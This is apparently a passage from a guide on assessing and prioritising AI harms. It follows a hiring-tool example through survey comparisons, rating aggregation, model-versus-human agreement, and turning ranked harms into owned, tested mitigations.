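*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short scenarios. The two groups' ratings of how likely the scenarios were had a correlation of 0.73, which again suggests that they put the scenarios in a similar order. However, the academics rated the risks lower on average, at 19 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 35 for the public.

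Among the academics, perceived benefit had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on whether they viewed AI positively, compared with about twice as much among the public. A panel of experts may therefore be more willing than the public to accept a harm for the sake of a useful product. But the academics thought it more likely than the public did that AI will favour certain groups of people, which is the concern behind entry 1.

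Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, from a 2025 US survey, reports that job loss worried the public more than experts, while both groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information. Both also worried about racial and gender bias, according to coverage of the survey by KIRO 7, a Seattle television station.

The answers also depend on which members of the public take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median estimate of between 40% and 60% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar permanent loss of control. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5%. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend. An open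 invitation to comment on the screening tool would similarly attract people who already have strong views about it.

When groups disagree, Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest checking whether they disagree about likelihood or impact. If recruiters and applicants, for example, disagree about how likely a harm is, the team should look more closely at its causes. If they disagree about how bad it would be, the team should trace what happens to the person affected.

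### A public vote on AI risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a larger attempt to let the public set priorities, which the organisers called an Alignment Assembly. In June 2023, 1,000 people, chosen to match the US population, completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as companies make AI safe. They saw two possible endings at a time and voted for the one they preferred, and they could also add endings of their own.

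The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants. Participants had written all five of the highest-scoring statements, so voting only on the organisers' list would have missed their top priorities. The highest-scoring statement was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely on something they don't understand. The lowest-scoring was that regulations should be removed and AI allowed to "run wild".

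Statements about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above misuse, which was the highest-ranked type of risk. Those statements describe ways to manage risks, so the result is partly a ranking of actions. If the team in the example wants applicants to rank harms, it should keep proposed fixes out of the vote.

The organisers' choices also limited what people could say. They removed statements they couldn't act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. An applicant might likewise object to software scoring people in the first place. The team should record that objection even though it doesn't fit a ranking of harms.

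OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. It joined a discussion with six participants and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It also promised research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but its response included no specific change to its priorities. Before asking applicants to vote, a team should tell them which decisions their votes could change.

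Voting on pairs takes little time but gives people little chance to learn or discuss. In another assembly, forty randomly selected US residents heard from experts and deliberated online over eight days. Brookings, a US research institute, hosted the launch of the results. A group of forty can easily leave out a minority. If 200 of the tool's 50,000 applicants use screen readers, a random group of forty has about an 85% chance of including none of them.

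### Averages, pairs and rankings

The simplest way to combine people's judgements is to have everyone rate each harm from 1 to 5 and take the mean. This treats the levels as evenly spaced and assumes that one person's 3 means the same as another's. The median, or middle rating, doesn't depend on even spacing, but it ignores how strongly people feel at either end.

In pairwise comparison, people judge only which of two harms is worse. Each harm can then get a score based on how often it wins, as the statements in the Alignment Assembly did. The team's main list now has eight harms, including the new entry about instant rejections, so there are 28 pairs to compare. The assembly's 136 statements made 9,180 pairs, far too many for one person, so large exercises have to combine answers from many people who each compare only some of the pairs.

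Majority votes on pairs don't always produce an order. Suppose three people rank three harms like this:

| | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Data leak | Inaccessible form | Misread CVs |
| Recruiter | Inaccessible form | Misread CVs | Data leak |
| Applicant | Misread CVs | Data leak | Inaccessible form |

By two votes to one, the raters judge the leak worse than the form, the form worse than misread CVs, and misread CVs worse than the leak. These majorities form a cycle in which each harm wins one comparison, so counting wins gives a three-way tie.

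Rank aggregation combines whole rankings. One common method, the Borda count, gives each harm points for its position in each ranking. With three harms, the worst gets two points, the second one point and the third none. Suppose three people rank the leak first, the form second and misread CVs third, while two people rank the form first, misread CVs second and the leak third. The form comes first with 7 points, followed by the leak with 6 and misread CVs with 2, although three of the five people think the leak is worse than the form.

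If the team had removed misread CVs while filtering the list, the same five people would have put the leak first, by 3 points to 2. Including a third harm can therefore reverse the order of two others, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few reasonable conditions. The team should choose its method before it sees the results, so that nobody can pick the one that favours their own priorities.

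### When a harm falls on a minority

The team now asks 100 applicants to rate from 1 to 5 how bad each of two harms would be for them personally. It makes sure ten of them use screen readers.

| Harm | Ten applicants who use screen readers | Ninety other applicants | Mean for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. The form is inaccessible | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 6. Rejection messages are confusing | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

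The mean for the form is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so it ranks below the confusing messages, even though it stops ten people from applying. The other methods also rank the form lower. The median is 1 for the form and 2 for the messages, and the messages win a pairwise vote by 90 to 10. With only two harms, the Borda count gives the same result as the pairwise vote.

Inviting more screen reader users would help only if they made up more than a quarter of the group, because only then would the form's mean exceed 2. In a random sample, about 0.4% of people would be screen reader users, and the form's mean would be close to 1.02.

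One remedy is to ask how bad the harm would be for the people it affects. The other ninety applicants would then probably rate the form's harm higher, but they would have to imagine a problem they have never had.

Another option is to keep a separate ranking for each group. The form comes first for applicants who use screen readers and last for everyone else, so the team can see the conflict that the mean concealed, but it still has to decide how to handle that conflict. It could rank each harm by the highest rating from any group, which would put the form first with a 5. That result depends on how finely the team divides people up. If each person were a separate group, any one of them could send any harm to the top. The team should therefore define the groups before it collects ratings.

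A veto goes further by letting one group, such as applicants who use screen readers, insist that the form stay above the cut-off, whatever everyone else thinks. If every group could veto every decision, the team would again have a list of urgent harms with no order. To prevent this, the team could allow each group one or two vetoes, ask for a written reason, and let a veto guarantee action before release but not first place. Someone would also need to speak for people who don't know that a harm has affected them, such as applicants whose CVs were misread.

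These remedies give extra weight to small groups of people who are badly affected. That is a moral choice, as is counting everyone's rating equally. Either way, the team needs to decide early what it wants from affected people. A survey may be enough to find missing harms, but a veto works only if the company has agreed to respect it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), which draws on interviews with 12 AI researchers and practitioners, aims to help teams choose methods of participation that suit their goals and practical limits.

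### How well language models agree with people

A language model can rate hundreds of harms in the time a panel takes to discuss a few. The best way to test its ratings would be to compare its severity scores with those of a large and varied group of people. Mengesha and colleagues ran a smaller test of an easier task, which was to decide whether a recorded incident matched a precise description of a harm. An incident matched if it involved the right people or systems and the right kind of event.

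They compared one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three people on incidents involving self-driving vehicles and with four people on incidents involving chatbots. The figures below show average agreement, again from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect:

| Judgement | Incidents | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | Vehicles | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Full match | Chatbots | 0.81 | 0.68 |
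| Right people or systems | Vehicles | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Right people or systems | Chatbots | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Right kind of event | Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Right kind of event | Chatbots | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model agreed with people on the full match at least as well as they agreed with one another. It did worse on some individual parts of the match, particularly in deciding whether a vehicle incident was the right kind of event.

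These averages come from only three or four pairings of the model with a person. In one chatbot pairing, the agreement was perfect, and the researchers suspect the person may have seen the model's answers. Without that pairing, the average of 0.81 would fall to about 0.75. They also ran the model only once, so it's unclear whether it would give the same answers again. They call the test a sanity check, not proof that the model is as good as a person.

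The human raters also recorded severity, but the researchers report agreement only on matching. Their results therefore support using a model to find relevant incidents for a person to check, but not to rank those incidents by severity. The model is old, and current models may do better at both tasks.

### Whether to automate severity scores

One argument for automating the ranking is that human ratings are unreliable. In the Farsight study, human raters agreed on severity only slightly more than chance would predict. People also get tired and may rate the first entry on a long list more carefully than the last. A model can apply the same written rubric to 800 entries and rerate them whenever the team changes the rubric. The team could then see which harms stay near the top under several reasonable rubrics.

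The main objection is that a severity score is partly a value judgement, for example about whether a lost interview is worse than a leaked home address. Saeri and colleagues faced the same problem with their human experts, and asked how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A model that agreed perfectly with people would still face this objection. If it accurately predicted applicants' average rating of the inaccessible form, it would output 1.4 and reproduce the problem with the average.

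Defenders of automation can reply that human scores contain value judgements too, and that teams rarely write them down. The rubric in a model's instructions has the advantage that anyone can read and criticise it, but it never covers everything. How the model applies a vague term such as "systemic" depends on what it learned in training, which the team can't inspect in the same way.

Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely moral. A team could use this distinction to divide the work. A model could handle more of the factual work, such as finding similar incidents, extracting the number of people harmed and pointing out missing evidence, while people would decide how to weigh an interview against a leaked address. The Delphi study used a model to summarise experts' comments for the other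 participants, who could also read the originals. Access to the originals matters because a summary can leave out a minority view.

If the team does ask a model for severity scores, people should write down their own first. Otherwise they could simply accept the model's, as the specialists who checked ExploreGen's labels may have done. The team can then discuss the harms on which the scores differ most. If the model gives the inaccessible form a 2 and the applicants who can't complete it give it a 5, the team should find out what the rubric left out before moving the form down the list.

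## From a ranked harm to a mitigation that is carried out

The team in the example has ranked the harms but has not yet changed the screening tool. Someone has to decide what to change, how much work each change deserves and who will do it. Many teams get stuck at this step. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, reports that a five-person startup and a large enterprise had similar trouble turning test results into action.

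### What an actionable entry contains

An entry is actionable if a colleague who missed every meeting could read it and start work. "Take care with older CVs" fails this test, because it names no action. A complete entry for the misread CVs might look like this:

| Part | Entry 8 |
|---|---|
| Harm | About fifty experienced applicants a year lose interviews because the tool drops jobs from older CV formats |
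| Cause the team can change | The CV reader skips text in columns and boxes, and the developers tested it only on recent formats |
| Mitigation | Compare the extracted text with the original file, and send the CV to a recruiter without a score if any text is missing |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the CV reader, by name |
| Deadline | Two weeks before release |
| Test of success | On 1,500 older CVs that the developers have never used, the tool either extracts every job or sends the CV to a recruiter |
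| Residual risk | Up to ten wrongful rejections a year, which the product director accepts until a review six months after release |

The cause has to be something the team can control. Applicants will keep sending old CVs, but the team can change what the tool does with them. Software such as RiskRAG can suggest a mitigation, but it can't determine who maintains the CV reader or how much residual risk the director will accept.

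If the test is too small, it can't show that the fix worked, even if every CV passes. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 applications each year use older formats. If all 1,500 test CVs pass, the team can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.2%, or ten applicants a year. If the team tested only 100 and all passed, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or 150 applicants a year, which is three times the harm the team started with.

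A small test is still useful for checking later changes. One practitioner quoted in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) wanted to reduce large benchmarks to "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". The team could choose thirty difficult CVs and run them after every update. The results would reveal an obvious fault but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

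A team can start from job roles to find an owner. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) assigns 22 guidelines for responsible AI to roles and project phases. The entry should still name a person, because engineers with the same role can each assume that another is doing the work.

A mitigation can also fail because of another harm on the list. This one sends unreadable CVs to recruiters, so it won't work if recruiters stop reading applications (entry 5). The team should record that dependence in both entries.

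### Harm reduced per day of work

Suppose the team has ten working days left before release. It has run the missing test for entry 1 and agreed on a common unit for comparing lost interviews, exposed data and confusion. It then estimates how much of each harm a fix would remove:

| Harm | Expected harm | Share removed | Units removed | Days needed | Units per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Qualified applicants from one group lose interviews | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
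| 4. Applicants' personal data leaks | 40 | 90% | 36 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 6. Rejection messages confuse applicants | 30 | 80% | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

harm removed per day = expected harm × share removed ÷ days needed

Spending all ten days on entry 1, unequal rejection, would remove 20 of the 170 units, while spending five days each on the leak and the messages would remove 60. Unequal rejection is the largest risk, but its fix is slow and only partly effective, perhaps because the tool learned from years of biased hiring decisions. Even if that fix worked twice as well as expected, fixing the other two would still remove more harm.

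*AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly separates importance from value for effort. More than 20 experts rated possible priorities for AI security, and the resulting agenda ranks them once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. Cost-effectiveness here means importance relative to the effort required and to how much others are already doing. That last factor could change the team's figures. If the company's security staff are already restricting access to stored CVs, five more days on the leak would remove fewer than 36 units.

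Mitigations may also differ less than they do in this example. In a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts expected cost-effective mitigation to lower mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the risk.

Choosing the fixes that remove the most harm per day doesn't always make the best use of a fixed budget. Suppose a team has ten days. One fix takes six days and removes 48 units of harm, or 8 a day, while two others take five days each and remove 35 units each, or 7 a day. If the team starts with the six-day fix, it has four days left, which is too few for either of the others. The two five-day fixes would have removed 70 units. With one possible fix for each of its eight harms, the team has only 256 combinations, and a spreadsheet can check them all.

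Fixes for the same harm overlap. If two fixes would each halve the risk of a leak on their own, and they work independently, together they would remove three quarters of it. Adding the two estimates would wrongly suggest that they remove all of it.

This method favours harms that a team can measure. An engineer can estimate how long it takes to rewrite a rejection message and can test whether applicants understand it, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much a training session would reduce the chance that recruiters stop reading applications. That harm would rank last if the team guessed 5%, but might rank first if it guessed 50%. The team should try both figures and, if the choice changes, spend a day finding out more before it commits the other nine days.

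### When the largest harm still has to come first

The calculation assumes the company is free to choose between the fixes, but the law may not allow that. *CENTRY* (2026), which describes a method for monitoring AI risk, says an organisation must check whether the intended use is permitted before it sets a risk budget.

Discrimination law is an obvious place to start for a hiring tool. As Constantinides and colleagues summarise, US law prohibits employment decisions based on characteristics such as race, sex, disability or an age of 40 or over, and the UK's Equality Act 2010 protects people against discrimination at work. A lawyer would need to judge whether a particular gap in the tool's scores breaks either law. If it does, the company can't make up for the breach by writing clearer rejection messages.

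One can also object to the total on grounds of fairness, because it counts every unit of harm equally, regardless of who suffers it. If the team fixes the leak and the messages, applicants from one group still bear all 100 units of unequal rejection. The same could happen at the next release, because their problem will still take a lot of work to fix. Someone who cares only about the total can reply that fixing the unequal rejection instead would leave 40 more units of harm, which also fall on real people. The team can't settle this disagreement from the numbers, so whoever makes the decision should write down the reason for it.

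Putting entry 1 first may not be enough either. After ten days of work, 80 of its 100 units would remain, and a tool that discriminates slightly less may still be unlawful. In that case the company needs to reconsider the ten-day limit or the product itself. It could delay the release, or release the tool without automatic scores until it has a better fix.

It therefore makes sense to first set aside time for whatever the law and the company's own rules require, then use the remaining days for the work that removes the most harm. If the required work takes longer than ten days, the release date has to move.

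### Where teams draw the line

Radiotherapy departments have long had to decide how far down a ranked list of risks to act. Many use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a treatment could go wrong, and one analysis identified 409 possible failures. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found that some teams had acted on only the top 5% of failures and others on all of them. They think the difference most likely reflects how much time and money each team had.

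Most teams do set a threshold. Of the 54 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* that listed failures or ranked risks, 48 defined a score above which a failure counted as high-risk. Their reasons for choosing a particular score can be quite practical:

- *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used a risk priority number (RPN) of 100, partly to keep the number of failures manageable.
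- *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* used an RPN of 125 for failures that staff should reduce and 250 for those they must reduce, based on the department's own experience.
- *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, an exercise by nine physicists in Ontario, included a rule that selected the top quarter of RPNs, any failure with a severity of 8 or more, or both.

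Gilmore and Rowbottom's own analysis covered lung cancer treatment at a UK hospital, where seven staff identified 36 possible failures in about 30 hours of combined work. Applying each rule to the scores from that hospital gives very different results:

| Rule | Failures selected, out of 36 | Includes treating the wrong patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of RPNs | 2 | No |
| RPN above 250 | 4 | No |
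| RPN of 125 or more | 6 | No |
| RPN of 100 or more | 8 | No |
| Top quarter of RPNs, or severity of 8 or more | At least 16 | Yes |
| All failures | 36 | Yes |

Treating the wrong patient had the highest possible severity, but staff thought it was unlikely and easy to detect, so its RPN was 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, which ranked it 31st. The failure with the highest RPN was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which had a severity of only 5. Lowering the cut-off from 250 to 100 doubles the number of failures selected but still leaves out treating the wrong patient, so the ranking is as much a problem as the cut-off. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend putting severity first and, in routine assessments, reviewing every failure for possible improvements.

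A percentage rule also selects the same number of failures from a safe process as from a dangerous one. A fixed score avoids this problem, but only if the scores mean the same thing each time. When staff at the UK hospital first scored separately, their scores for half the failures differed by more than 5 points on at least one ten-point scale.

The team in the example has only eight harms on its main list, so it can review them all. It could start with the fixes the law requires, then address any harm in the top severity band, and then choose the fixes that remove the most harm per day of work until time runs out. Each harm it leaves for later gets a written reason and a review date. An executive should sign the list, since running out of time doesn't make the remaining risks acceptable.

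### Asking the public who should act

Engineers tend to suggest mitigations that engineers can carry out. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues instead asked members of the US public who should do what about harms from generative AI in the news media, such as misinformation and unemployment.

To choose ten types of harm, the researchers first ranked the candidates by a weighted average, with a weight of 0.4 for severity and 0.2 each for plausibility, magnitude and effects on vulnerable groups. A policy expert among them then replaced three of the top ten, including changing job roles, with lower-ranked harms that policy seemed more likely to influence. A harm can therefore be dropped because nobody knows what to do about it, so a team that makes such swaps should keep a record of the harms it removes.

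Forty people read short stories about the harms and wrote down pairs of an actor and an action, such as schools teaching pupils to question what they read. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that no policy could implement, which left 228 pairs. Another 86 people said how much they agreed with a sample of the pairs and rated each one as low, medium or high priority.

Governments appeared most often in the proposals but did worse in the ratings:

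| Actor | Share of all 228 pairs | Share of the five top-priority pairs for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

Fact-checking was the most common type of action among the top priorities, while bans and strict limits on AI usually came near the bottom. Counting how often each idea was proposed would have missed some popular ones. For example, only one proposal would require technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation algorithms, but it was among the highest priorities for loss of control.

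The ratings did less to shorten the list, because participants gave high priority to 48% of the items they rated and low priority to only 19%. They did not have to choose between actions and had no information about costs. Barnett and colleagues considered some of the proposals implausible, such as employing more fact-checkers, and others politically dangerous, such as having governments punish people for sharing false information. The participants were not a representative sample, and the researchers present the results as material for policy discussion.

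A team could ask applicants to suggest actions and say who should carry them out, for example "Recruiters should read a sample of rejected applications." The team could then estimate how many days each action would take and how much harm it would prevent. Applicants may also name someone the team hadn't considered, such as a trade union that could review complaints.

### Where AI help improves a plan

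In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps teams working together in person. They designed the assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then evaluated it in ten more with 54 others. Teams listed the benefits and risks of an AI system, sorted them into groups and proposed mitigations. Some teams could consult the assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and others worked without it.

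In the design workshops, the researchers asked for risks specific enough for another developer to act on. For a companionship chatbot, "mental health" was too vague, but a developer could respond to "sycophantic relationships with the companion" by adding pauses or prompts for reflection.

The evaluation covered this chatbot and a medical system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Outside raters, who worked in law or AI engineering, scored the results. These are the figures for mitigations:

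| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number proposed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Likelihood that someone implements it (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.55 | 4.79 | 4.94 |
| Effectiveness (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The teams with AI did significantly better on all three ratings for the chatbot, but only on effectiveness for the kidney system. AI also made the risks they found for the kidney system more distinctive, but not significantly more plausible or severe. Govers and colleagues suggest that teams benefit most when they know enough about a subject to build on the assistant's suggestions. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, so a current one might help more with specialised systems.

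There were ten workshops, so each comparison involves only a few teams, and one unusually good team could have noticeably changed the result. The raters were not transplant specialists, and their effectiveness scores are predictions because nobody carried out any of the mitigations.

Teams used the assistant least when first coming up with ideas, and more when grouping risks and choosing mitigations. They mostly turned to it when they were stuck or short of time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Participants particularly liked having it sort their notes into groups. They had found an earlier version intrusive because it offered ideas without being asked.

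A drawback of using AI late is that people are in a hurry by then. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". If mitigations are the last item on the agenda, a team could easily accept a plausible suggestion because nobody has time to question it. This is another reason to discuss mitigations in a separate meeting.

### Why planned mitigations stall

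Good mitigation plans often go unfinished for reasons that have little to do with the harm they address. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, studied 107 assessments of systems at a large audio-streaming company and interviewed eight people involved. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 practitioners from ten organisations. The two studies describe many of the same obstacles.

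Ownership is one of them. At the streaming company, many systems used data from other teams' systems, and a team that found a problem often had little influence over the team that could fix it. Some systems had changed hands in reorganisations, and their new owners didn't fully understand them. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 15 of 35 developers of AI agents described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their role. If the screening company buys its CV reader from a supplier, the engineer named in entry 8 may be unable to change it. The owner would then need to be someone who can renegotiate the contract.

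Time is another obstacle. Teams at the streaming company lacked the time and engineers to run the tests the central guidance recommended. They also struggled to put the problems they had found ahead of other commitments until the company made this work an official priority. Ten developers in *The Perils of Agency* said mitigation competed with business priorities, and nine put it off because of time pressure.

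Where nobody officially has the job, volunteers may take it on. Varanasi and Goyal found practitioners who taught colleagues about responsible AI and organised the work on top of their normal duties, often without recognition. Two said that people had given it up because they couldn't keep doing both jobs.

Familiar problems also tend to get attention first. Of the 23 practitioners, 18 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which had established rules and dedicated staff. Their teams often postponed aims that were less familiar or had no agreed measure. In the example, this habit would lead a team to address the data leak before the inattentive recruiters, regardless of how the two were ranked.

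At the streaming company, some teams had measurements but no threshold for when to act. They asked for acceptable limits on fairness measures, alerts when a system crossed them, and a scorecard to help them prioritise. The test of success in an actionable entry sets such a limit for a single harm.

Customers can block a mitigation too. One company in Varanasi and Goyal's study was automating street lights and wanted to prioritise high-crime areas so that they stayed lit. The client objected that vandals would damage the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. The developers put the proposal in their backlog and stopped pursuing it.

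The assessments at the streaming company led teams to start formal projects that improved recommendations and search, limit their use of data to what they needed, and add safeguards against unintentionally amplifying content. Ashar and colleagues, who ran the assessments, list these results but don't say how many of the problems teams fixed. They recommend including this work in employees' goals and performance reviews. For the screening tool, the simplest version of this would be to put the ten days in the same schedule as the new features, so that anyone who wants to take them back has to ask.

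### Meeting a harm while the design can still change

Harms are harder to mitigate when they are discovered late. An engineer told Varanasi and Goyal that fairness problems often meant rebuilding a model "from the ground-up", because the cause was usually in the data. A team that considers the same harm before building anything can choose a different design.

*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of cards for this early stage. Some cards describe what AI can do, and 24 others each pair a human value, such as autonomy, with questions about possible harm. Designers can also place two values on the axes of a chart to see where their idea falls.

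Twelve designers used the toolkit for about 45 minutes each to plan an AI product for students or city residents. One sketched a feature to detect stress and suggest breaks. After placing the card for autonomy beside the one for creativity support, the designer realised that the system was making a choice that belonged to the student, and restructured the whole concept. Another had planned a personalised news feed for each resident, but worried that neighbours would no longer share the same picture of their neighbourhood, so kept the personal feeds and added a shared one that no algorithm would reorder.

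Designers who saw the harm cards within the first ten minutes changed the core of their idea an average of 3.26 times, compared with 1.84 times for those who saw them later. This is weak evidence that timing caused the difference, because the early group had more time left to make changes. A revision also isn't necessarily an improvement. Neither average is possible from whole-number counts in groups this small, so the researchers may have weighted the revisions, or the figures may contain an error. The designers' accounts of what they changed and why are more convincing.

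An earlier version of the toolkit had sliders for scoring each value from 1 to 7. In a survey of 30 designers, 21 questioned the sliders, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. Participants expected the sliders to lead people to debate the numbers instead of the ethical questions, so the researchers removed them. They also moved the cards from a separate website into software designers already use, after 26 of the 30 said they were reluctant to leave their usual tools. A team's list of mitigations will probably get more use if it is in the system where engineers already track their work.

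If the screening tool's designers had considered wrongful rejection at this stage, they might have built a tool that extracts each applicant's experience and shows it to recruiters beside the original CV, with no score and no automatic rejection. Recruiters could then notice jobs the tool had missed. But the company would have to pay people to read 50,000 applications a year, and tired recruiters can be biased too, so this design would need its own list of harms.
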